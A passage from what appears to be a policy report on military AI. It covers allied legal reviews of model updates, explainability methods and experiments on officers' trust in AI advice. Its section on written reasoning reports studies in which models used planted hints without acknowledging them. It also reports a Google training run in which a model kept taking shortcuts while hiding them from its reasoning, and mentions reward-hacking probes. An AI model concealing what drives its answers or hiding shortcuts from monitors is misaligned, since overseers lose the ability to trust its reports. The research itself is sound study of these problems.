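Updates are harder to manage. Suppose the enemy starts hiding launchers under farm tarpaulins, and A retrains its model to find them. The new version catches more launchers but also marks more ordinary farm trucks. If A installs it overnight, B's officer will be relying on a version that B's review did not cover. The officer will see the same screen the next morning, and perhaps the same score of 0.85, but the score will mean something different.

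British policy is to review any change in a system's use or capability. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, by the British barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers, similarly argues that an update to how a system selects or engages targets can make the system legally new. Reviewing every update in full would be slow. Khachatryan warns that an update could wait for weeks in a European export office while lawyers trace the new training data, and the enemy can change its tarpaulins in less time than that.

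Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* suggests a compromise for the US Army, in which the base system gets a full legal review and lawyers in the theatre of operations review later modifications. Allies could adapt this by agreeing in advance which changes need a new review, such as a new type of target or retraining on new enemy tactics. A would send test results with each of these changes, and B could keep the old version until its lawyers had decided. This need not take long, since the UK Ministry of Defence already allows oral reviews of urgent equipment, with full written advice to follow.

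Khachatryan also mentions a shared NATO review cell, which could pool technical staff that smaller allies lack. By his account, fewer than half of NATO's members conduct formal reviews. Each government would still have to make the final decision, because a NATO office cannot take over a member's treaty obligations.

### Two warnings from 2020

In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February of that year, noted that allies' AI strategies used similar words without clear agreement on how to apply them to a particular military system. He was less concerned with autonomous weapons than with software that sifts surveillance data or defends networks, which NATO officials discussed more. If such software sped up decisions, some allies might feel it bypassed the North Atlantic Council, where members decide by consensus, and might turn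 against using AI at all.

Hill's worry about vocabulary was well founded. NATO has since adopted common principles, but its members still disagreed in Geneva in September 2026 about what a commander must be able to do after launch. There is less evidence of the backlash he feared. By spring 2024 NATO was promoting AI as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making", according to CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*.

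In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues more broadly that some allies will have AI and others won't, so those with it may end up doing more of the fighting. A similar imbalance arose over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision weapons. Allies will also hesitate to share the raw data that AI needs, because it can expose their intelligence sources. AI will leave them less time to negotiate, and leaders who cannot see how a system reached its answer may not trust it.

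The argument about data has the best support. The Dutch experience against Islamic State shows how unequal access affects a smaller ally, even without AI, and Khachatryan's example adds the problem of secret software. The evidence for the argument about trust is weaker. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 25 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 13 percent in Japan and 43 percent in Turkey. The respondents were members of the public answering a general question, so their answers are little evidence of whether a Turkish officer would accept a target supplied by the United States.

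The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Militaries want faster targeting, and *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends changing how they delegate authority so that they can act quickly and at scale. Delegation is a sensible answer to Lin-Greenberg's concern because governments can negotiate it before a crisis. But it also takes individual decisions away from them, which Hill thought allies might resent. Public examples of AI rushing an allied political decision are hard to find, so this part of the argument remains mostly a forecast.

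As one remedy, Lin-Greenberg proposes secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several countries feed secret data into one calculation and see only the result. A coalition could then identify targets without anyone revealing its sources. But C's officer would receive a location with none of the evidence behind it, and would be even less able to verify the target than the Dutch were in 2015.

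### The comparison with landmines and cluster munitions

Lin-Greenberg accepts that obstacles to allied cooperation are not new, and coalitions have dealt with some difficult ones. Most NATO members joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States joined neither, but the allies kept fighting together. When Britain and Canada ratified the landmine treaty, they declared that merely taking part in operations with a country that uses mines would not count as assisting in their use.

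The cluster munitions treaty addresses this problem in Article 21, which lets members take part in operations with countries that might use cluster munitions. Members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request them when they alone control the choice of munition. A Dutch officer could therefore request American air support but not cluster bombs. A similar rule for AI might let B work alongside an ally whose weapons select their own targets, while forbidding B's officers to request those weapons.

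NATO has never required allies to have identical laws before they can share AI. According to Hill, it takes a pragmatic approach and expects each country to follow the laws that apply to it.

The comparison with cluster munitions works less well for software that advises people. An officer can find out whether an aircraft is carrying a cluster bomb, but it is much harder to see how a model influenced a target list, particularly after several headquarters have edited the list. Retraining can also change a model overnight, a problem that doesn't arise with a cluster bomb. Even for cluster munitions, the Dutch government and some members of parliament disagreed over whether the ban on assistance also prohibited their transit through the Netherlands.

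Allies could label every target with the name and version of any model that helped produce it, and keep that label on the target as it moves between headquarters. A country could then write a caveat against a particular model, or against any version its lawyers have not reviewed, and its national representative could enforce it.

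## How AI outputs are explained, and tests of whether the explanations are true

Knowing which model nominated a target doesn't explain why the model chose that target. Gunning, who managed research on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, listed what users want to know about an AI system in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017): why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. No single method answers all of these questions, and some methods produce convincing but wrong answers. An explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes what produced the output.

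### What each method tells an operator

Suppose again that a model scores a truck beside a farm at 0.85 as a rocket launcher. The simplest way to explain the score is to use a model that people can read. A decision tree, for example, might flag any vehicle that is hot, longer than eight metres and parked under netting. An analyst can see which branches the truck followed, so the tree needs no separate explanation. This works for a short list of measurements but not for raw video, because another program, usually a neural network, first has to decide that a patch of pixels is netting. Analysts still can't read that network, which is the part most likely to make a mistake.

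Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. For a picture, the result is usually a heat map that colours the areas with the most effect on the score. If the model labels an object a truck but the colour lies on the barn behind it, the analyst has good reason to distrust the label.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, the truck would have scored 0.4 if its engine had been cold. The analyst can then check whether the engine is hot for some innocent reason. Counterfactuals did well in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people that compared six kinds of explanation. But many changes could lower a score, and the software shows only one or two.

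Software can also retrieve similar past cases, such as the three training images closest to the one being analyzed, and show what each vehicle turned out to be. If the new image shows a vehicle on a farm and all three matches show open desert, the analyst learns that the training data may contain few farms. However, the software selects the closest images by the model's own measure of similarity, so they may match because of a shadow.

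The score measures the model's uncertainty, and it is calibrated if 85 of every 100 vehicles that score 0.85 are launchers. A score that was calibrated in testing can be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose the test set had equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks, and this score appeared on 17 launchers for every 3 ordinary trucks. If the farmland has 49 ordinary trucks for every launcher, the same score will appear on 17 launchers for every 147 ordinary trucks. Only about one in ten vehicles with this score would be a launcher, even though the model works exactly as it did in the tests. A heat map would not reveal this problem, so someone has to estimate how common launchers are in the area.

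Language models can write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model might write that the truck left a known depot at night and parked under cover. This is the easiest kind of explanation for an officer to use, since it resembles what a human analyst would write. It is also the hardest to trust, because it is another output of the same model and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

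### An attribution worked by hand

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Engineers now use the rule to divide a model's score among its inputs.

A hypothetical model uses only two cues, heat and movement. It gives a target score of 0.2 with neither cue, 0.5 with heat only, 0.4 with movement only and 0.9 with both, so the two cues together raise the score by 0.7. This rise can be divided between the cues by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one adds.

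| Order | Added by heat | Added by movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then movement | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Movement, then heat | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Heat gets a credit of 0.4 and movement gets 0.3, which add up to the whole rise of 0.7. The method is attractive partly because the credits always add up to the whole rise.

The averages also don't show the effect of combining cues. Heat alone adds 0.3 and movement alone adds 0.2, so if the cues worked separately, the score with both would be 0.7 instead of 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes from the combination, and Shapley's rule gives half of it to each cue. An operator who sees "heat 0.4, movement 0.3" can't tell that the model responds especially strongly to hot things that move.

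The attribution also depends on the starting point. If engineers compare the target with a warm parked truck instead of a scene with neither heat nor movement, heat is already present, so the explanation attributes the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9 to movement. Each attribution is correct for its own starting point, so the screen should show which one applies.

Ten cues give 1,024 combinations to score, and a photograph has too many pixels to score every combination. Software therefore groups pixels or scores only a sample of the combinations, so the result is an estimate.

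Even an exact attribution cannot show whether the object is a lawful target, which is the most important question. Heat and motion can also come from a tractor that has been ploughing all morning. If the object is a launcher, the officer still has to consider who is near it and what destroying it would achieve. The model's inputs include neither fact, so attributing the score to those inputs cannot provide them.

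### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US Army was interested in explanation well before deep learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a DARPA-funded review, traces the term "Explainable AI" to an Army system for training commanders. That system's explanations covered the task, not how the AI worked.

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme aimed to help end users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them well. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes research on more explainable models, better ways of presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. One technical strategy, model induction, treats a trained model as a black box and fits a simpler model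 to its behaviour. People can read the simpler model, but it explains the original only where their outputs match.

The programme tested its methods on about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough. In self-driving research at the University of California, Berkeley, letting people advise a car through written rules raised their trust more than explanations alone did.

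These results support DARPA's aims less than they seem to, because people can prefer a false explanation, and more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. The Berkeley finding is still useful because it addresses Gunning's last question, about correcting errors. An analyst who learns that a model relies on heat could provide the information that farmers plough in the mornings, if the model has some way to use it.

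Soldiers use after-action reviews to go back over what happened in an exercise. Researchers adapted this procedure for people assessing an AI, and those who followed it found more of the AI's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms. Structured practice at finding mistakes may therefore matter as much as the explanation people are shown.

DARPA's programme helped create a large field with uneven standards of evidence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2022 that researchers still had no standard way to compare methods, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that researchers often don't test explanations on people. The programme ended before large language models came into wide use, so its results apply only indirectly to their written reasoning.

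### Whether heat maps are faithful

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reproduces an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Software drew two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other that it was a transverse flute. The maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring, since the colour is on the dog. But the map shows only where the relevant pixels are, not what about them made the model choose "husky".

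Engineers can test a heat map by covering the coloured area and checking whether the model's score falls. They can also scramble the model's trained weights and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it never depended on what the model had learned. The most direct test is to plant a false cue. Engineers might train a model on pictures in which every launcher has a small mark in one corner, confirm that the model relies on the mark, and then check whether the map highlights it. This test works because the engineers already know what the model relies on. Researchers test written reasoning in much the same way.

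### Tests of written reasoning

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning included planted hints that had influenced their answers. Researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should include the hint. In these cases, the hint appeared in 25 percent of the accounts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of those from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

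Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 percent of cases, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap.

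The share of explanations judged faithful also depends heavily on the scoring method. One automated judge rated 69.7 percent of the cases as faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and three other judges rated 82.6 percent of the same cases as faithful. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3 and 98.9 percent. A contract that required "90 percent faithful explanations" would therefore mean little unless it specified the test.

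How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it 79.4 percent of the time when it said that the correct answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 percent when it said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and 35.5 percent when it said that the model had given that answer before. If headquarters staff tell a model that the intelligence chief thinks the truck is a launcher, the model may agree for that reason but write an explanation about depots and netting instead. The chief would then mistake the model's agreement for independent support.

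By a rough keyword count, models in Young's data mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so a staff officer who saw only the answers would miss most of the admissions. Even the full trace can mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes earlier research that used signals inside models to detect that they had settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning as if they hadn't.

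The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found some factors that affected models' decisions on job, loan and university applications but never appeared in the reasoning. A military tester could look for such factors in target files, for example by changing the name of a village and checking whether the score changed.

The most encouraging results come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They compared simple hints, which state the answer, with complex ones that a model has to work out, for example by solving an arithmetic expression. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without saying so 38 percentage points more often than expected by chance, but only 5 points more often for complex hints. Most of the 11 models tested showed little or no hidden use of complex hints. This is probably because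 a model has to write down calculations that are too long to do in one step, although some models may have been less inclined to use a hint after working through it.

For military use, this suggests that written reasoning is more trustworthy for planning than for recognition. A model probably has to write down much of its work to schedule twelve aircraft around fuel, weather and air defences. It may not need to write anything to label a truck, so its written explanation could easily be made up after the decision.

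Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often disclosed hints they could have followed silently. That is good, but it means disclosure is partly a habit that training can change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

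A longer passage from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that the model kept using the shortcuts. Words associated with them appeared 61 percent less often in its reasoning, while signs of them in its solutions increased by 26 percent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

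If an army penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a person's ethnicity, the model may learn to leave ethnicity out of the text but still use it in its decisions. Testers would do better to vary ethnicity in the inputs and measure the effect on those decisions.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that unfaithful reasoning persists in the most advanced public models, though developers' internal tests show improvement as models become more powerful. Another approach examines the model's internals instead of its text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this sort of cheating, and describes probes, small programs trained to detect it. Probes need access to the model's internals, which suppliers often keep secret, and a probe that detects cheating would not explain why a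 truck scored 0.85.

### Wood's argument that explanations are often unnecessary

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair military AI, but do much less for those who use it in combat.

Wood begins with autonomous weapons that use little or no AI, such as close-in ship defences. A soldier who can predict when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without knowing why it fires each shot. Some opaque systems also pose little risk of hitting the wrong target. His example is AI that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight, where civilians are unlikely to be present.

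When an opaque weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Explaining its possible decisions beforehand doesn't help much either, because a list covering every angle, temperature and type of light would be too long to use.

Wood thinks explanations can do harm when a person supervises the system. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, while a full one may take too long to read or require an engineer's training to understand. Explanations may also lead commanders to believe that anyone can operate the system, or become an "ethical check box" that replaces proper training.

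Wood would rather have handlers who train with one system over a long period, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A good handler can't read a dog's mind but knows when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food and for something disgusting to roll in. A stranger with a written guide would still struggle to tell them apart.

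Wood's example from war is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, none of which was a problem of unexplainable software.

Wood is right that explainability is useless during a mission for many autonomous weapons, including the anti-radar munition from earlier sections. But investigators will still need an explanation if that munition hits a clinic, so explainability can be a sensible requirement even for these weapons.

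Wood accepts that explanations help engineers troubleshoot. But he assumes throughout that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false targets, and an investigator has to find out whether they did. An investigator also can't rely on a handler's feel for a system, because nobody else can inspect that feel. In the Vincennes case, for example, the ship's recorded data showed that the airliner was climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending.

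The argument is weakest for decision support. If a model identifies a truck as a launcher, the commander needs reasons to believe it, though these need not be the model's reasons. A second drone's film of launch tubes could settle the question, as opening a suitcase does when a police dog barks at it. An officer who has only the model's score has no such check. When no other source is available, the commander has to rely on the model's reasons, which help only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model actually reached its output.

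Familiarity is also harder to build with software than with a dog. A model can behave differently after it is retrained, and one program may serve hundreds of analysts who work in shifts. Wood's advice to train people thoroughly with the system they will use is still good, but it implies updating the model less often or retraining its users after each important update. Either would slow down armies that want to change their models quickly.

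### What developers, reviewers, operators and investigators need

A single requirement for "explainability" covers people with very different questions and amounts of time. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, propose sorting requirements by source, depth and scope. Roughly, source is whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself or is constructed afterwards, depth is how far into the model it goes, and scope is whether it covers one decision or general behaviour. An army could specify all three for each role.

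| Role | Main question | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model keep making this kind of mistake? | Attributions for thousands of test images, the training data and the model's weights |
| Reviewer | Where does the model fail, and are its explanations faithful? | Error rates by terrain and weather, and results of planted-cue tests |
| Operator | Should I believe this output now? | A score calibrated for the area, the part of the image that mattered, and other sources |
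| Investigator | What happened, and who knew what? | The stored input, the model version, and what the screen showed |

A developer can spend a week on one strange result and tolerate explanations that are technical or incomplete. A single heat map proves little, but if a thousand highlight the road instead of the truck, the developer knows to collect pictures of trucks off the road.

Reviewers, including the lawyers who check weapons before use, decide whether and where forces may use the system. They rarely need to know why the model gave an individual label, but they need to know whether the explanations on the operator's screen passed tests like those above, because a misleading explanation can be worse than none. If the explanations failed, the reviewer could approve the model and have the supplier remove the explanations from the screen.

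In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) argue that explanation is especially important in coalitions, where decision-makers may lack technical training and rely on unfamiliar sensors that belong to others. They recommend layered explanations, which show different people different amounts of detail. Operators have the least time, so an officer might see only a calibrated score and a warning that the model has performed badly near farms, while a technical adviser opens the underlying attribution. Preece and Cerutti also want people to be able to give the system information it lacks, much as in the Berkeley driving research.

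Wood's objection still applies to the top layer, because a summary short enough to use in combat may leave out the factor that matters. The warning about farms is therefore probably more useful to the officer than a reason for the score. The warning is based on measured errors, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether any explanation is faithful.

Investigators have time for tests that nobody could run on the day. If the army kept the image and the exact model version, investigators can rerun the model, cover parts of the image and calculate new attributions. They also need a copy of the explanation the operator saw, even if it was false, because it affects whether the operator's decision was reasonable. With a language model, they need the original reasoning and every instruction that staff typed, since a second run may produce different text. If the supplier deleted the old version after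 an update, investigators can only test its replacement, which may have scored the same image differently.

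## Experiments and surveys with operators, officers and the public

An explanation or warning is useful only if it helps the person reading it make a better targeting decision. Researchers test this by giving people a task and advice from a machine, then counting how often the advice changes their answers. Most participants have been civilians, although recent studies have also recruited cadets and senior officers.

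### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tail. The participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They practised on five pictures, then classified ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst suggested an identification, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether each suggestion was right or wrong.

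Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they followed the AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a quiz and questions about what people had used and heard of. After AI advice, people with the weakest background had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-day course on AI could make a soldier more likely to follow AI advice uncritically than no course would.

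This curve has several limitations. Nobody in the experiment took a course, and people with different backgrounds in AI may differ in other ways too. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data at the upper end. A switch also isn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Participants got an average of 53 percent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

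In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants to imagine controlling an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave an opinion that was actually random, though it had warned them only that it could make mistakes. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

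When the robot disagreed with them, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and 423 online participants did so 67.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. They changed their decisions about firing roughly as often. A talking humanoid robot was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (67.9 against 65.1 percent), so using a plain military screen would probably not prevent this deference.

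Horowitz and Kahn's 23 percent is not directly comparable with these much higher rates, because it includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer and there was nothing to change. In a choice between two options, advice that is right half the time will disagree with people about half the time, so Horowitz and Kahn's participants probably switched in about 46 percent of disagreements. That is much closer to what Holbrook and colleagues found.

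Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it did make people less accurate. But participants would have struggled to tell that the robot's advice was random, because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot that was 90 percent accurate would still have disagreed with a participant who was 72 percent accurate in about four of the 12 trials, compared with six for a random robot, and few people would notice the difference.

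An officer using a new targeting program may wait weeks to find out what a strike hit, or may never find out. The officer therefore can't learn from experience how good the program is, and needs error rates that testers have measured in similar conditions.

### Whether cadets do better than civilians

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same aircraft task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex,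 practice scores and views of AI.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, since they got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and the civilians got 52 percent. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, because the surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT came out in between.

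More encouragingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made little difference. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between extensively tested advisers and those still in testing. The cadets' response shows a modest form of calibrated trust and is a good argument for putting test results on the operator's screen.

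Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. They conclude that algorithm aversion, or refusing good advice because it comes from a machine, was much more common than automation bias. The figure probably does not support this conclusion. If 702 civilians each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45 percent of them, there would be about 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis contains 1,592, close to that total, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. A participant who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

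The result for wrong advice is more reliable. Cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them, yet it did so less often.

General attitudes to AI didn't predict behaviour well. On an index of trust in AI from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59, even though wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often. Background in AI didn't predict mistakes in this sample either, which is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's curve. However, Kahn and colleagues tested only for a straight-line relationship, and such a test could miss a rise followed by a fall.

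A more reliable system may also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen a program label 500 trucks correctly has little reason to check the next label closely.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

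A useful explanation should make people reject more of a system's mistakes without rejecting its correct advice. Experiments have had mixed results, which seem to depend on how easily people can check the explanations.

Some of the best results come from military research on displays for controlling several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants chose between two plans that a software agent proposed for each mission. The simplest display showed the plans, a fuller one added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also showed its uncertainty. As the display gave them more information, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

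That agent was much simpler than today's AI, and an operator can check its reasoning. If the agent chooses a boat over a drone because the boat will arrive sooner, the operator can verify that on the map. Nobody can check a neural network's reasons for labelling a truck in the same way, so the result may not apply to target recognition.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested AI explanations on civilian tasks. Participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

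In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggest why results differ. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. When an explanation takes as much work to check as the original problem, many people accept the answer without checking it.

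For the truck beside a farm, a useful explanation might therefore be a box around the launch tubes in a sharp image, because an analyst can check whether the tubes are there. A message that heat contributed 0.4 to the score gives the analyst nothing to look for, but it may still make the label seem more scientific, which would produce the effect that Bansal and colleagues found.

Other remedies make people think before they accept an answer. Holbrook and colleagues mention a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. An army could require analysts to study an image before they see the AI's label, or show the label only on request. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments committed to an answer before they received advice, and many still changed it. Answering first is therefore not enough by itself,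 and it would slow down a system that the army probably bought for its speed.

The way an agent is presented can affect trust even when it gives no explanation. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people labelled targets together with a software agent, and distrust was highest when the agent only offered advice. In that condition its messages stated what it "thinks" a target is, while in another they reported that it had already marked the target. The paper suggests that the word "thinks" may have made people wonder about the agent's reasons, which it never gave. In another small experiment, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people recruited through Facebook guided aircraft past enemy fire with an AI's recommendations. The title states the main result. An agent's wording and rank don't indicate how accurate it is, so both could easily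 distort trust.

### Exercises with serving operators

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI advisers with professional operators in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The commander of the squadron that hosted the experiments told the U.S. Department of War that the aim was to test new tools in conditions resembling real battle management.

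In the second experiment, AI tools produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported that the solutions were about as accurate as human planners'. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to 90 percent. With about 300 solutions per problem, a commander could examine only a few and would have to trust the process that selected them.

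American, British and Canadian operators took part in the third experiment, in which seven teams of developers supplied tools for planning attacks and other operations. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were viable. The best machine tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of their plans were viable. Sceptical operators came to trust the tools. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

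The speed advantage is probably real, but the quality comparison is less informative. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force, compares the best machines with typical human performance. The account omits the number of operators and how the judges decided that a plan was viable. Human operators also had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them.

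The rise in trust is not evidence that the operators trusted the tools the right amount. To test whether they did, the organisers would have had to plant some bad plans and count how many the operators caught. They watched for hallucinations, the plausible but false outputs that language models sometimes produce, and saw none. That is reassuring about the tools, but it is little evidence of whether the operators would have caught errors, because there were none to catch.

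### What senior officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a fictional AI technology in a large war (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The survey randomly varied features such as precision, purpose and civilian casualties, which makes it possible to estimate how much each feature affects trust.

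Precision had a large effect on trust, which rose from an average of 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Officers also trusted AI more when it was used to gather intelligence rather than for strikes, when a person kept some control, when the risk to civilians was lower, and when it contributed more to the mission. These preferences suggest that the officers would not accept a machine's advice uncritically, although survey answers are weaker evidence than decisions made under time pressure.

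International regulation also raised trust. Lushenko had expected this partly because officers learn to follow the law of armed conflict. But he also suggests a less admirable reason, that international rules may spread the blame when AI kills civilians. If that is part of the appeal, rules meant to strengthen accountability could make some officers feel less responsible.

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) summarised service members' overall attitude as questioning the merits of working with AI. Yet even the moderately precise system scored above the middle of the trust scale, so "cautious" might describe them better than "sceptical". Lushenko also cites a study by Miron and colleagues, which found that broadly similar considerations shaped the attitudes of senior British officers. This is some evidence that American officers are not unusual, but the two studies don't measure whether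 British and American officers would trust the same system equally.

The nine features in Lushenko's survey did not include the AI's ability to explain itself. The results therefore can't show how much precision an officer would give up for a better explanation, a choice armies may face when they buy software.

### What allied publics accept

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people about military AI in early 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Taiwan and the seven NATO countries in the table below. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate respondents found six uses, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The table gives the NATO countries' averages for four of these uses.

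| Country | Analyse satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
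| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |

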